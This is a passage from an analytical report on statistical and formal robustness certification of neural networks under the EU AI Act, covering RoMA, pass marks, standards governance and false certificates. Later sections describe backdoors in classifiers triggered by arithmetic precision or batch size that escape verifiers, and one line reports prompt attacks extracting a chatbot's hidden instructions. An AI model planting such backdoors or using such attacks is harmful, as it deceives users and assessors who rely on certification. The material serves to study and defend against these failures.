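*Bounding the Black Box* proposes turning such rates into a legal test. A competent authority, rather than the developer, first publicly sets the highest tolerable failure probability and the operating domain, meaning the input variations under which the system has to keep working. The developer then estimates an upper bound on the failure rate with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, and the system passes if the bound does not exceed the tolerable probability. After a material update, the new version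 is sampled against the same two parameters.

The tools need the model's confidence scores but not its weights, so a supplier whose product returns only a label would have to expose the scores too.

RoMA works on one image at a time. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, estimate the chance that a random disturbance makes the network give a confidently wrong answer, in five steps:

1. Perturb. Make, say, 1,000 copies of the image and move every colour value in each copy by a random amount, up to a fixed limit.
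2. Record the highest wrong confidence. Run each copy through the network and note the highest confidence score of any label other than the original one.
3. Test for normality. Use the Anderson–Darling test, which is sensitive to extreme values, to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve.
4. Transform the scores if they do not. The Box-Cox transformation replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, and software picks the λ that brings the result closest to a bell curve. If the scores fail the test again, RoMA returns no result.
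5. Read off the tail. Count how many standard deviations the failure threshold lies above the average score. The normal distribution converts that number into a probability.

The last step is included because failures are often too rare to count. Testing a thousand copies can't distinguish a failure rate of one in 10,000 from zero, but the spread of the scores may show how close the network comes to failing.

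For one CIFAR-10 image, the wrong scores averaged 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. Levy and Katz set the threshold at 0.6, about 1.7 standard deviations above that average. Roughly 4% of disturbed copies should exceed it, so the image gets a robustness score of about 96%. For another image, after a transformation, the threshold was 3.7 standard deviations above the average, giving a failure chance of around one in 10,000.

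The 96% is easy to misread. A wrong label with a confidence above 0.5 always beats the right one, and the average here is almost exactly 0.5. So the network mislabels about half of the disturbed copies of this image. Most of these errors do not count because their confidence is below 0.6, on the assumption that a safety-critical system would warn its operator in such cases. If the product gives no warning, the failure rate for this image is about 50%, not 4%. (*Bounding the Black Box* uses the letter δ both for this confidence threshold and for the tolerable failure probability, which does not help.)

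### From one image to a category

gRoMA extends the estimate to a whole category, such as "ship". The tool of Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023), in *gRoMA*, draws a sample of images from the category, runs RoMA on those that the network classifies correctly, and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to work out how far the average may be off. For n independent values that all lie between a and b, the chance that their average exceeds the true mean by t or more is at most

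exp( −2nt² / (b − a)² )

In the published demonstration, which used 100 images for each CIFAR-10 category, the average scores ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for airplanes. The airplane images all showed Airbus A320-200 airliners. The calculated chance of an error larger than five points was below 0.16% in every category.

The margin is at least ten times larger than the failure rates, so even at face value these figures bound the failure rate for ships at about 5.5%, not 0.5%. The average also leaves out images that the network misclassifies even without any disturbance. The network's ordinary accuracy was 93.7%, so these errors are far more common than the failures gRoMA measures.

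The use of Hoeffding's inequality is also doubtful. It needs limits that no value can exceed, and robustness scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The gRoMA calculation instead uses a much narrower range of five standard deviations either side of the mean, estimated from the sample. With the full range, 100 images and a margin of 0.05, the formula gives exp(−0.5), or 61%, which guarantees almost nothing. Getting down to 0.16% would take about 1,300 images per category, which is quite feasible.

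A per-category score is still useful for regulation. In the original RoMA experiments, a random disturbance caused a confident error for 2.9% of cats but 0.6% of trucks, a difference that an overall average would hide. With per-category scores, an authority could set a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.

### How far the validation reaches

The main evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate comes from Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*. They compared it with Exact Count, a formal method that divides up the input space and calculates the failure rate precisely. Exact Count finished within 24 hours on six small artificial networks:

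| Exact failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

No estimate is off by more than one percentage point. But the table does not support the conclusion in *Bounding the Black Box* that the method can provide the accuracy that mission-critical domains demand. Every network in the table fails at least one time in ten, too often for anyone to certify it. An error of one percentage point is ten million times a failure rate of one in a billion. The two largest errors also make the network look safer than it is. Exact Count ran out of time on five aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where failures are rarer, so there is nothing to compare RoMA's estimates with.

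The normality assumption often fails. Levy and Katz found normal scores for only 1,282 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images before applying the transformation. With the transformation, RoMA returned a result in 82% of cases in one experiment and 90.48% in another. When RoMA returns no result, they suggest using a larger sample or other images. Choosing other images is harmless in research, but in a certificate the sample would no longer be random, because images without a result would drop out. A cautious assessor could count each of those images as a failure, which would make the failure rate at least 9.5% even in the better of the two experiments.

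The 2025 comparison also covered text, which is harder. It used two versions of BERT, a small language model, trained to label sentences as positive or negative. When the disturbance replaced words with similar ones, the scores were normally distributed for 81.60% of sentences in one version and 75.07% in the other. When it introduced typing errors, the scores weren't normally distributed even after the transformation. The robustness estimates from 500 sentences, 94.44% and 93.94%, were still close to the exact values of 94.61% and 93.84%. This suggests that ordinary sampling works at failure rates of 5% or 6%, but it provides almost no evidence about rare failures.

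For such cases, *Bounding the Black Box* offers two fallbacks. The developer can check every possible disturbance, which is feasible only when there are few of them. Or the developer can narrow the domain until the scores are normally distributed, for example by certifying word substitutions instead of typing errors, and flag the rest as uncertified. But the authority is supposed to fix the domain in advance, and under the second option the domain would depend on which disturbances suit the statistical method. People would also still make typing errors, which the certificate would not cover.

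### The braking example and one failure in a billion

*Bounding the Black Box* applies the procedure to a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. The tolerable failure rate, borrowed from aviation, is one in a billion per operating hour. The authority splits this budget between kinds of disturbance, weighted by how often each occurs:

total rate ≈ Σ (share of time with disturbance i) × (failure rate under disturbance i)

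The disturbances are glare, scratches on the lens, and sensor noise. For illustration, suppose glare is present 2% of the time, scratches are present 0.1% of the time, and noise is always present. The budget would then allow 20 failures in a billion under glare, 100 under scratches and 0.5 under noise, since 0.02 × 20 + 0.001 × 100 + 0.5 = 1. The scheme is sensible, although it leaves out glare on a scratched lens.

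The example stops there. It describes no particular network, reports no sample of images and measures no failure rate, so it illustrates the paperwork without showing that any system could pass. It does mention that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples a rate of one in a billion needs at 99% confidence, but it omits the answer. Solving the formula for n, with values between 0 and 1, gives

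n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At 1,000 images per second, that would take about 73 million years. A test with zero failures needs far fewer:

| Failure rate to demonstrate | Trials needed with zero failures | Samples for a Hoeffding margin of that size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 × 10¹² |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

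All figures are for 99% confidence. Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it does not use the fact that failures are rare. It allows for the largest possible variance of values between 0 and 1, so a margin a thousand times smaller takes a million times as many samples. The zero-failure test would take only 53 days at the same speed, but it needs 4.6 billion independent, correctly labeled images, and a single wrong answer means the test fails.

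The units don't match either, because the target is a rate per hour and gRoMA estimates a rate per image. A camera that takes 30 frames a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misread frame counted as a failure, one error in a billion images would mean one failure in about 9,300 hours, which is 108,000 times the target rate. Meeting the target would require an error rate of 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ per image, and the zero-failure test would need about 5 × 10¹⁴ images.

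A real system would probably brake late only after misreading several frames in a row. If it took three and frames failed independently, an error rate of about one frame in 50,000 would be low enough. But a network that misses a pedestrian in an unusual coat will likely miss the same pedestrian in the next frame, so the failures aren't independent. As Zhao notes, rates per input and rates per hour are not interchangeable, and a provider who converts one into the other has to justify the model used for the conversion.

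RoMA seems to avoid these sample sizes by extrapolating from a normal distribution. In that distribution, one score in a billion lies at least six standard deviations above the average, while the highest of 1,000 scores typically lies a little over three above it. Beyond that, the estimate depends on the assumption that the distribution keeps its shape where there are no data. Even if it does, the average and standard deviation of 1,000 scores are uncertain enough to make the estimated failure rate wrong by a factor of five in either direction.

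If the curve does not keep its shape, the error can be enormous. Suppose one disturbance in 10,000 falls into a small pocket where the network is confidently wrong. With 1,000 copies, RoMA would miss the pocket about 90% of the time. The scores could then look normal and lead to an estimated failure rate of one in a billion, when the true rate is 100,000 times higher. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that such pockets are common in large networks and could lead to an unsafe system being certified.

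Extrapolation also reduces only the number of perturbed copies needed per image, not the number of images. gRoMA averages failure rates over images, and a few bad images can dominate a very small average. If one image in a million has a 1% chance of failure, such images alone contribute ten failures in a billion, which is ten times the allowed rate. A developer who samples a few thousand images will almost certainly miss them.

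### Why random disturbance says little about an attacker

Levy and Katz explicitly assume accidental disturbances, such as a scratched lens or a bad connection, as reliability engineering has long done. For accidents, how often a fault causes a failure matters more than whether the fault exists. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults would each show up roughly once in 5,000 years. Removing a hundred of these helps less than removing one fault that shows up every five years.

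But an attacker who knows of a 5,000-year fault can trigger it today. The weighted sum from the panda example shows how much more effect deliberate changes can have than random ones. When n input values each move by ε in random directions, with weights of equal size m, the shift in the total has a standard deviation of ε·m·√n. An attacker who chooses every direction can shift the total by ε·m·n, which is √n times as much. For an image with 150,000 colour values, that is about 390 standard deviations, so random sampling would almost never produce it.

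Nessler and colleagues also conclude that the random testing they propose does not measure the risk of an attack on its own, because adversarial examples usually lie outside the distribution that a provider samples from. Under the AI Act's paragraph on attacks, the provider therefore still has to rely on certified accuracy, with its much higher bound.

### Weighting robustness by use

Another approach starts from the operational profile and adds robustness evidence to it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and calculate

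failure rate = Σ (share of use in cell i) × (failure rate within cell i)

Suppose the traffic-sign classifier has just two cells, day and night, and fails on 0.1% of daytime photographs and 2% of night-time ones. If 90% of its photographs are taken by day and 10% at night, its overall failure rate is 0.29%. For a night-time delivery firm with the opposite mix, the rate is 1.81%.

If a robustness certificate proves that every input in a cell gets the correct label, that cell's failure rate is zero and needs no sampling. The provider estimates the rate in the other cells by random testing. The method then combines the uncertainty of all these estimates into one upper bound on the overall failure rate, with a stated confidence. This seems the most promising way to get from certificates to a failure rate, because it uses certificates where they exist and does not treat every uncertified input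 as a failure.

The method works well on a toy problem. Zhao and colleagues used a dataset of points in a square, each with one of two labels, and divided the square into 250 × 250 cells, small enough that all points in a cell should share one true label. They counted any cell that still contained both labels as always failing, which is suitably cautious. For cells without data, they included the classifier's own prediction in the vote on the true label, so in those cells the classifier is partly assessed against its own output.

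At the same resolution, a CIFAR-10 photograph, with its 3,072 colour values, would need 250³⁰⁷² cells, nearly all of them empty. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, adapt the method to larger problems and try it on underwater and ground vehicles. They also derive a limit for the classifier from a safety target for the whole vehicle, and set out their reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument backed by evidence. An assessor can follow that argument step by step and challenge each assumption, including how the provider estimated the operational profile.

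The weights should also cover small variations. By default, RoMA treats every disturbance within the limit as equally likely, though it accepts other distributions. Real glare brightens one region of the picture, and a scratch stays in the same place for months. Zhao asks providers to show that their disturbances preserve the meaning of the input and occur about as often in testing as in practice, but a small distance in pixel values does not establish either.

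### The draft standard on statistical methods

ISO/IEC 24029-3, the planned companion to the standard on formal methods, would give such estimates an official framework. ISO (2025) circulated the draft for comment in December 2025. Voting closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO still lists the document as under development.

The draft's clause on "statistical reliability engineering" closely resembles the proposal in *Bounding the Black Box*. The provider sets a critical probability beforehand and estimates how likely the network is to violate the robustness property. The network counts as robust if the estimate is below the critical probability. The draft states that these methods, unlike some formal ones, are not sound.

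The draft mentions multi-level splitting, a cleverer way to find rare failures than RoMA's extrapolation. The tester finds the score that only the worst 10% of disturbed copies exceed, generates new copies from those, and repeats. Nine rounds reach a probability of one in a billion, with perhaps a few thousand copies per round and without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve. The method can still miss an isolated pocket of failures if the scores around it are not unusually high. Like RoMA, it reduces the number of copies needed per image, but not the number of images.

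The clauses on thresholds prescribe neither a sample size nor a confidence level, which is a serious gap. Suppose a provider sets the limit at 1% and tests 100 images without a failure. The network passes with a measured rate of zero, but by the 3/n rule the true rate could be as high as 3%. A provider with a bad network therefore has a better chance of passing if it tests less. The final text could fix this by requiring the upper end of a confidence interval, calculated as Zhao and colleagues do, to be below the limit.

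The draft is stricter about drift. Providers must regularly collect data that represent actual use and check the network against the original thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. Here too, a small sample can miss a large rise in failures. If a provider checks 300 photographs a month and the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, about three out of four monthly checks will still find no failures.

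## Setting the pass mark

Once the provider has a number, such as the X-ray classifier's certified accuracy of 60%, somebody has to decide whether it is high enough. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an "appropriate level" of robustness but, as Tamponi and colleagues point out, sets no threshold for what is acceptable. Under the Act, providers must consider both the system's intended purpose and the state of the art, so the required level should rise with the harm a failure would do and as methods improve. These two tests conflict when a product needs more robustness than any known method can deliver, because it can then match the state of the art and still not be safe enough to sell.

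### One figure for everyone, or one for each sector

The simplest rule would be a single figure in a European standard, say 70% certified accuracy at two steps out of 255 for every image classifier. Providers would know what to aim for, and no company could pick a pass mark that its product already meets. The criteria for reviewing AI standards favour such precision. As the European Commission described them in February 2026, a standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests must be reproducible and objectively verifiable.

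However, tasks differ too much for a single pass mark. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) observes that a miss rate acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis. Tasks also differ in difficulty. The Airbus and ONERA tool certified 98% of handwritten digits against rotation but only 18% of photographs in 200 classes, so the digit classifier would easily meet a 70% pass mark that the photograph classifier could not.

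Bisconti and Galisai therefore want the general standard to define the tests and a separate profile for each sector to set the pass marks. A clinical profile might set a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears), while a rail profile would apply the same tests with different pass marks. Tamponi and colleagues also want sector standards, although they note that the Commission's Joint Research Centre would allow them only where strictly necessary.

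Sector figures are probably the best long-term answer, but they will take years. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) had to ask for a small drafting group to finish six of their most delayed AI standards, which were general rather than sector-specific. A sector can also be too broad for a single figure. The kidney and tuberculosis classifiers both detect disease in images, but they need different perturbation sets. Bisconti and Galisai add that where two authorities share oversight of a product, each may assume that the other is checking it.

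### A figure the provider declares

Until such standards exist, the provider could declare a figure and then have to meet it. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turn this idea into a formula. Their framework consists of 43 automatic checks that run before and after a provider releases a new version of a system. The one for robustness requires a pass rate of at least

required rate = max( floor, baseline − tolerated loss )

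The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerated loss is how far the system may fall below it. The floor comes from outside the provider, either from a published benchmark or, once one exists, from a harmonised standard. The provider records all three with their sources so that an assessor can dispute any of them.

Paul and Nandy apply the rule to attack tests, but it would work equally well with certified accuracy. They give no values, so the figures here are invented:

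| Case | Floor | Baseline | Tolerated loss | Required | Measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider A at launch | 60% | 72% | 5 points | 67% | 71% | Pass |
| Provider A after an update | 60% | 72% | 5 points | 67% | 65% | Fail |
| Provider B | 60% | 62% | 5 points | 60% | 61% | Pass |
| Provider C | 60% | 72% | 15 points | 60% | 61% | Pass |

The rule works best in the second row. Provider A's update is still above the floor, but customers bought a system with a claimed 72%, and the check stops a worse one from replacing it unnoticed. The third row is more troubling, because B passes with a less robust model than the one A has to withdraw. A provider who expects this will claim as little as possible or, like C, declare a generous tolerance. Publishing the baseline in the instructions for use would help, since a low claim would then reduce sales.

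The baseline also has to stay where it was at the first assessment. If A could file a new baseline after every update, its rate could fall from 72% to 67%, then to 62%, then to 60%, and it would pass each time. The measured rate should be the lower end of a confidence interval. If A scores 69% on 1,000 images, the one-sided 95% lower bound is 66.6%, so A misses the required 67%.

Paul and Nandy tried the framework on a chatbot for regulated advisory services. Of 200 attacks, 23% extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8% got it to give prohibited advice. They report that both rates "exceeded" the threshold, but the threshold is a minimum pass rate, so they presumably mean that the pass rates of 77% and 92% were too low. If so, the required rate was above 92%. They don't disclose the threshold, or the floor and baseline behind it, although the paper's central principle is that providers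 should declare such numbers.

The floor is the weak point for certificates. Nobody has published an accepted benchmark for certified accuracy on chest X-rays, so the provider would have to choose the floor too. The pass mark would then amount to a promise to do roughly as well as claimed, which is still useful because an assessor can refute it.

### Comparison with the best available method

A regulator could instead require a result close to the best anyone has achieved on the same task. This pass mark would rise as results improve, without a committee having to revise it. It also fits the Act's requirement that systems be "as resilient as possible" to accidents.

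It is hard to tell which method is best, because certified training has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, and most research papers report only one setting. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned each method automatically and compared the methods' whole Pareto fronts, the sets of results where one kind of accuracy can improve only if the other gets worse. They found that earlier advances were smaller than researchers had assumed and that different methods had different strengths. A provider can therefore make its own method look good by choosing which other method to compare it with. A fairer test is whether any known method would have given higher certified accuracy at the same ordinary accuracy.

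The best available result may also be poor. In the 2026 verification competition, no tool proved any traffic-sign classifier robust on any image in the set, so a comparison with the best result there would set the pass mark at zero. A cautious regulator might refuse to approve a product on this comparison alone, but still require a provider who ignored a clearly better method to explain why.

### What robustness costs in ordinary accuracy

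A high pass mark can make a product less accurate in ordinary use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) informally states a theorem that explains why. Some classifiers get their accuracy from many weak clues, which a robust classifier has to ignore.

Suppose a classifier can use one strong clue, which is right 90% of the time, and 10,000 weak ones. Each weak clue is a number that averages +0.04 for one class and −0.04 for the other, with independent random variation of standard deviation 1. A single weak clue is almost useless. The average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its expected value is four standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and it is almost always right. But an attacker who shifts each weak clue by 0.08 toward the other class moves that expected value to four standard deviations on the wrong side. A classifier that must withstand this attack has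 to rely on the strong clue, and its accuracy drops to 90%.

*VanillaBench* (2026) measures the loss in practice by comparing models trained to withstand attacks with ordinary models, including some of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, with changes of up to 4 steps out of 255, the robust models had an ordinary accuracy of between 50% and 84%, compared with 93.58% for the ordinary reference model, a loss of roughly 10 to 44 points. The loss was still substantial when the architectures were matched. These models have no certificates, but the comparison by Melis and colleagues showed a similar loss for certified models.

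Two recent papers report higher certified accuracy with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. Adding more noise to a smoothed model usually lowers its accuracy, yet *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) doubled the noise and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 2.0 from 5.4% to 24.8%, with "minimal loss" of ordinary accuracy. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports higher certified and ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 than earlier certified models. Better methods clearly reduce the accuracy lost to certification, but neither result shows that a certified model can match the best uncertified one.

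### Who bears the cost

An average can hide a group of inputs with almost no protection. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (2026) tests smoothed classifiers that decide whether the person in a celebrity photograph is smiling, and counts the certificates separately for each answer as the noise increases. With the usual noise, which is equally strong in all directions, certified accuracy at high noise levels is still 45%, but most of those certificates are for faces that aren't smiling. If the two classes were equally common, an average of 45% could mean certified accuracy of 90% for one class and 0% for the other.

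A likely reason is that heavy noise hides the smile, so the classifier defaults to "no smile", and that default is very stable. The study's alternative, which adds noise along realistic variations of a face, kept useful certified accuracy for both answers.

The same effect would be dangerous in the X-ray classifier, whose default answer is "healthy". If 100 of 1,000 X-rays show tumours, and the provider certifies 846 of the healthy images and 4 of those with tumours, the classifier's certified accuracy is 85%. An attacker may still be able to hide the other 96 tumours.

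Gaps between classes are common under attack as well. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a 2021 finding by Benz and colleagues that robust accuracy can vary by more than 30 points between classes. A stricter rule may widen the gap, because adversarial training with larger perturbations makes results more uneven, according to research cited in *Principal Eigenvalue Regularization for Improved Worst-Class Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2025). A pass mark should therefore apply to each class, and to each group of patients or applicants whom the system might treat differently. This requires larger samples, since with only 100 tumours the uncertainty can reach ten points either way.

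### A higher score with more mistakes

Two of the CIFAR-10 networks from the 2026 verification competition show the choice a regulator may face. Imagine that they are candidates for the same product, and count the results per 10,000 images:

| | Smaller network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong on the unaltered image | 1,646 | 1,463 |
| Wrong, or right without a certificate | 3,396 | 3,972 |

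The smaller network has the higher certified accuracy, 66.0% against 60.3%, but makes 183 more everyday mistakes. Let q be the share of images that somebody attacks, and k the harm from an error under attack, where an everyday error counts as 1. If every image without a certificate falls to the attacker, the smaller network does less harm when

q · k · (3,972 − 3,396) > (1 − q) · (1,646 − 1,463)

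If an error under attack does as much harm as an ordinary one (k = 1), the smaller network is the better choice only if attackers alter at least 24% of all images. If they alter one in a thousand, an error under attack has to do about 317 times as much harm as an ordinary one. The comparison is biased towards the smaller network, because it counts undecided images as failures and the wider network has more of them. If all the undecided images are in fact robust, the wider network is better with or without an attack.

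A regulator should prefer the wider network for chest X-rays, where attacks are presumably rare and every missed tumour matters, but the narrower one for a malware filter, since nearly everyone who writes a harmful file wants it to get past the filter. A pass mark of 65% certified accuracy would exclude the wider network from both uses. To avoid that, a rule also needs a minimum for ordinary accuracy, and the balance between the two must depend on how likely an attack is.

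### How to pass without being robust

The easiest way for a provider to game a pass mark is to shrink the perturbation set. LipNeXt's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 81.7% for changes of length 36/255 and 55.8% for changes of length 108/255, so a provider could meet an 80% pass mark by choosing the smaller length. The standard or the authority should fix the set in advance, and the provider should report results at that size and several larger ones.

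A provider can also raise its score by choosing which images to test. Suppose 70% of a car's photographs are easy, and the provider can certify 90% of the easy ones but only 20% of the hard ones. Its true certified accuracy is 69%. If it discards half of the hard photographs as "poor quality", the figure rises to almost 78%. The remedy is to draw the test images at random from the written operating domain and to list every image the provider excluded, with the reason.

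Leaving abstentions out of the denominator inflates certified accuracy. If a smoothed model certifies the right answer on 600 of 1,000 images, abstains on 250 and fails on the other 150, its certified accuracy is 60%. Without the abstentions, it would be 80%. The denominator has to include every image in the sample, and the provider should state the abstention rate separately.

Comparing scores with different denominators can also mislead people unintentionally. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) compares certified accuracy, which counts errors and abstentions as failures, with a score under attack that covers only inputs the model classified correctly before the attack. The gap reaches 30 points on one dataset. The paper notes the mismatch but interprets the gap as evidence that its certificates are conservative, although the different denominators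 may explain some of it. A standard also has to say that a certificate counts only if the predicted label is correct, because the definition by Melis and colleagues does not state this condition.

The last trick, tuning the model to the metric, is harder to detect because every reported number is true. A developer can train the model for exactly the perturbation size in the rule and neglect everything else. The provider should have to report ordinary accuracy, accuracy under attack and results for each class alongside the certified score. After the provider has frozen the model, the assessor should also test it against a disturbance of the assessor's own choice. This will probably reveal a model that does well only on the announced test.

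### Who may choose the number

A pass mark of 85% for traffic signs leaves the other 15% without a guarantee. How much risk road users should bear in exchange for cheaper or more accurate cars is a question of values, which expertise in neural networks does not answer. In the EU, though, a technical committee would write such a figure into a standard. CEN and CENELEC set up this committee, JTC 21, in 2021. According to Bisconti and Galisai, national delegations prepare the draft, and the national standards bodies then hold an enquiry and a formal vote.

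Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this process to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It argued that harmonised standards are part of EU law, as the Court of Justice has ruled, and that the people who write them should work as openly as lawmakers. The committee does not publish its minutes or its experts' affiliations, and Corporate Europe Observatory believes that a few large companies dominate it. The group wants consultants to name their clients. Campaigners have also asked the European Commission (2025) about the committee's reliance on ISO standards, since small firms, academics and civil society have less of a voice at ISO. This concern applies to robustness because the detailed methods for it come from ISO/IEC.

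In its defence, the Commission argues that turning legal duties into specifications takes specialists from industry, and that companies are the main users of the result. It also cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Organisations representing consumers, trade unions, small firms and environmental interests receive EU funding to follow the work. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to a standard after its citation.

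These are real safeguards, but outsiders can't check the claim about balance. The questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and even there the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert. A count of experts is also weak evidence of who has the time to write the text. The small group that CEN and CENELEC asked for in 2025 draws on experts who were already active, and the wider working groups receive its drafts only for information and final comments.

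The Commission says it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the procedure was followed and the legal aims are met. A pass mark looks like technical content, so the Commission could have the least say over the choice with the most obvious ethical weight. It can still refuse to cite a standard that protects people too little, but only after the committee has chosen the pass mark.

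The inquiry ended on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) reports that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of standards to be meaningful, but she suggested ways to make the process more transparent. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records her public call for more openness on 27 November. Whether the law requires public access to agendas, minutes or lists of participants remains an open question. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records her noting in April that the Court requires public access to finished standards but has not ruled on these other documents.

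More openness would show who chose a pass mark, but the committee would still choose it. It would be better for the committee to define the test and the reporting rules and for a public authority to set the pass mark, as *Bounding the Black Box* proposes. The Commission could do this through the "common specifications" that the Act lets it adopt when standards are missing or inadequate. In February 2026 it had no plans to use them for AI and was considering guidance instead.

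## Checking that the proof holds for the deployed system

A product can reach the pass mark with a certificate that is false, or with one that is true of a slightly different program from the one customers run. Rounding, software bugs, file conversion and routine updates can each cause these problems.

### Computers round and most proofs don't

Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which can have unlimited digits, but computers keep a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, the next number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 gives 0. In the 64-bit format it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1 in both formats. A network adds up millions of products, and the chip, the software library and the number of images in a batch can all change the order in which it adds them.

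Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, first used floating-point rounding errors to produce false certificates. They looked for images almost exactly at the certified distance from a decision boundary, where a rounding error is enough to change the result. They mainly targeted verifiers that calculate robustness exactly. A certifier that underestimates robustness might be safer, because the underestimate could be larger than the rounding error.

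Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested whether rounding produces false certificates in the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which multiplies out a network's Lipschitz constant. Murray found false certificates for all three of its image networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search around ordinary test images found none at the radii people use, 0.141 to 0.3. Rounding is therefore a minor concern for an honestly trained 32-bit network of this kind.

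Rounding error becomes a serious problem if somebody has tampered with the weights. Murray added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the output layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, but in 32-bit arithmetic the large numbers cause the small digits that determine the answer to be rounded away. The network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 out of 10,000. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the certified distance that gets a different label. The same change produced 204 false certificates on pictures of clothing and 370 on CIFAR-10. All three counts are minimums because the search was incomplete.

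Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, went further and planted backdoors triggered by how the computer does its arithmetic, regardless of the image. A hidden neuron calculates a sum like the one above, and the result determines whether the classifier gives wrong labels. One of their digit classifiers was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another scored 98.11% when a graphics chip processed ten images at a time and 0.11% when the same chip, with the same library, processed them one at a time.

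All eight verifiers in the study detected the batch-size backdoor, but none detected a backdoor triggered only by a precision different from the verifier's own. Four also missed a backdoor that depends on a less convenient order of addition. That backdoor was triggered in one of the eight environments tested.

A provider that builds on downloaded weights should therefore repeat the accuracy and attack tests on the device it will sell, with the final library and batch size. This would expose all the backdoors above that activated, but it would prove nothing about rounding in general. Szász and colleagues think a sound proof is feasible if the device always adds numbers in the same known order and the verifier follows that order, but they offer no tool for producing one.

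Murray does offer one, for networks made of fully connected ReLU layers. It adds an error term, E, to the usual Lipschitz check:

margin > L · ε + E

where L is the Lipschitz constant and E bounds how much rounding can distort the margins anywhere within distance ε. This check rejected every false certificate from the earlier searches. The provider can also measure the actual rounding error on each test image with a 64-bit run, which makes E smaller.

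| Network | Certified accuracy, ignoring rounding | Allowing for 32-bit rounding | The same, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The loss is small for the first two networks and large for the third. In 16-bit arithmetic, neither the check nor ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knows of that accounts for rounding in networks this large, certifies anything. This is a problem because developers often use 16-bit formats to make networks faster. Jia and Rinard suggest using quantised networks, which calculate in whole numbers and so avoid floating-point rounding. The provider then has to verify the quantised version.

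### Bugs in the verifier

Tobler and colleagues found ordinary programming mistakes in an earlier certifier. They took a digit classifier with no special robustness training and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next. This leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged, but a bug made the certifier calculate a Lipschitz constant that was far too small. The certifier then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at radius 1.58, yet Tobler and colleagues found changes of that size that altered the classifier's label for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images. A second bug certified any output in which every label had the same score, at any radius, although a tie has no margin.

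The easiest check is to attack the images that have certificates, since a single successful attack shows that something is wrong. Here, the attack would have shown that the robust share could be at most about 13%.

Running a second verifier also helps. When two tools in the VNN-COMP competition disagree, the organisers ask for the counterexample and run it through the network themselves. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one faulty answer for eight of the thirteen tools. Agate, an unfinished prototype, had 955, NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. The winner, α,β-CROWN, had one, and the runner-up, vibecheck, had none recorded. These counts include cases where a tool reported a counterexample but did not supply it, so not every faulty answer was a false proof.

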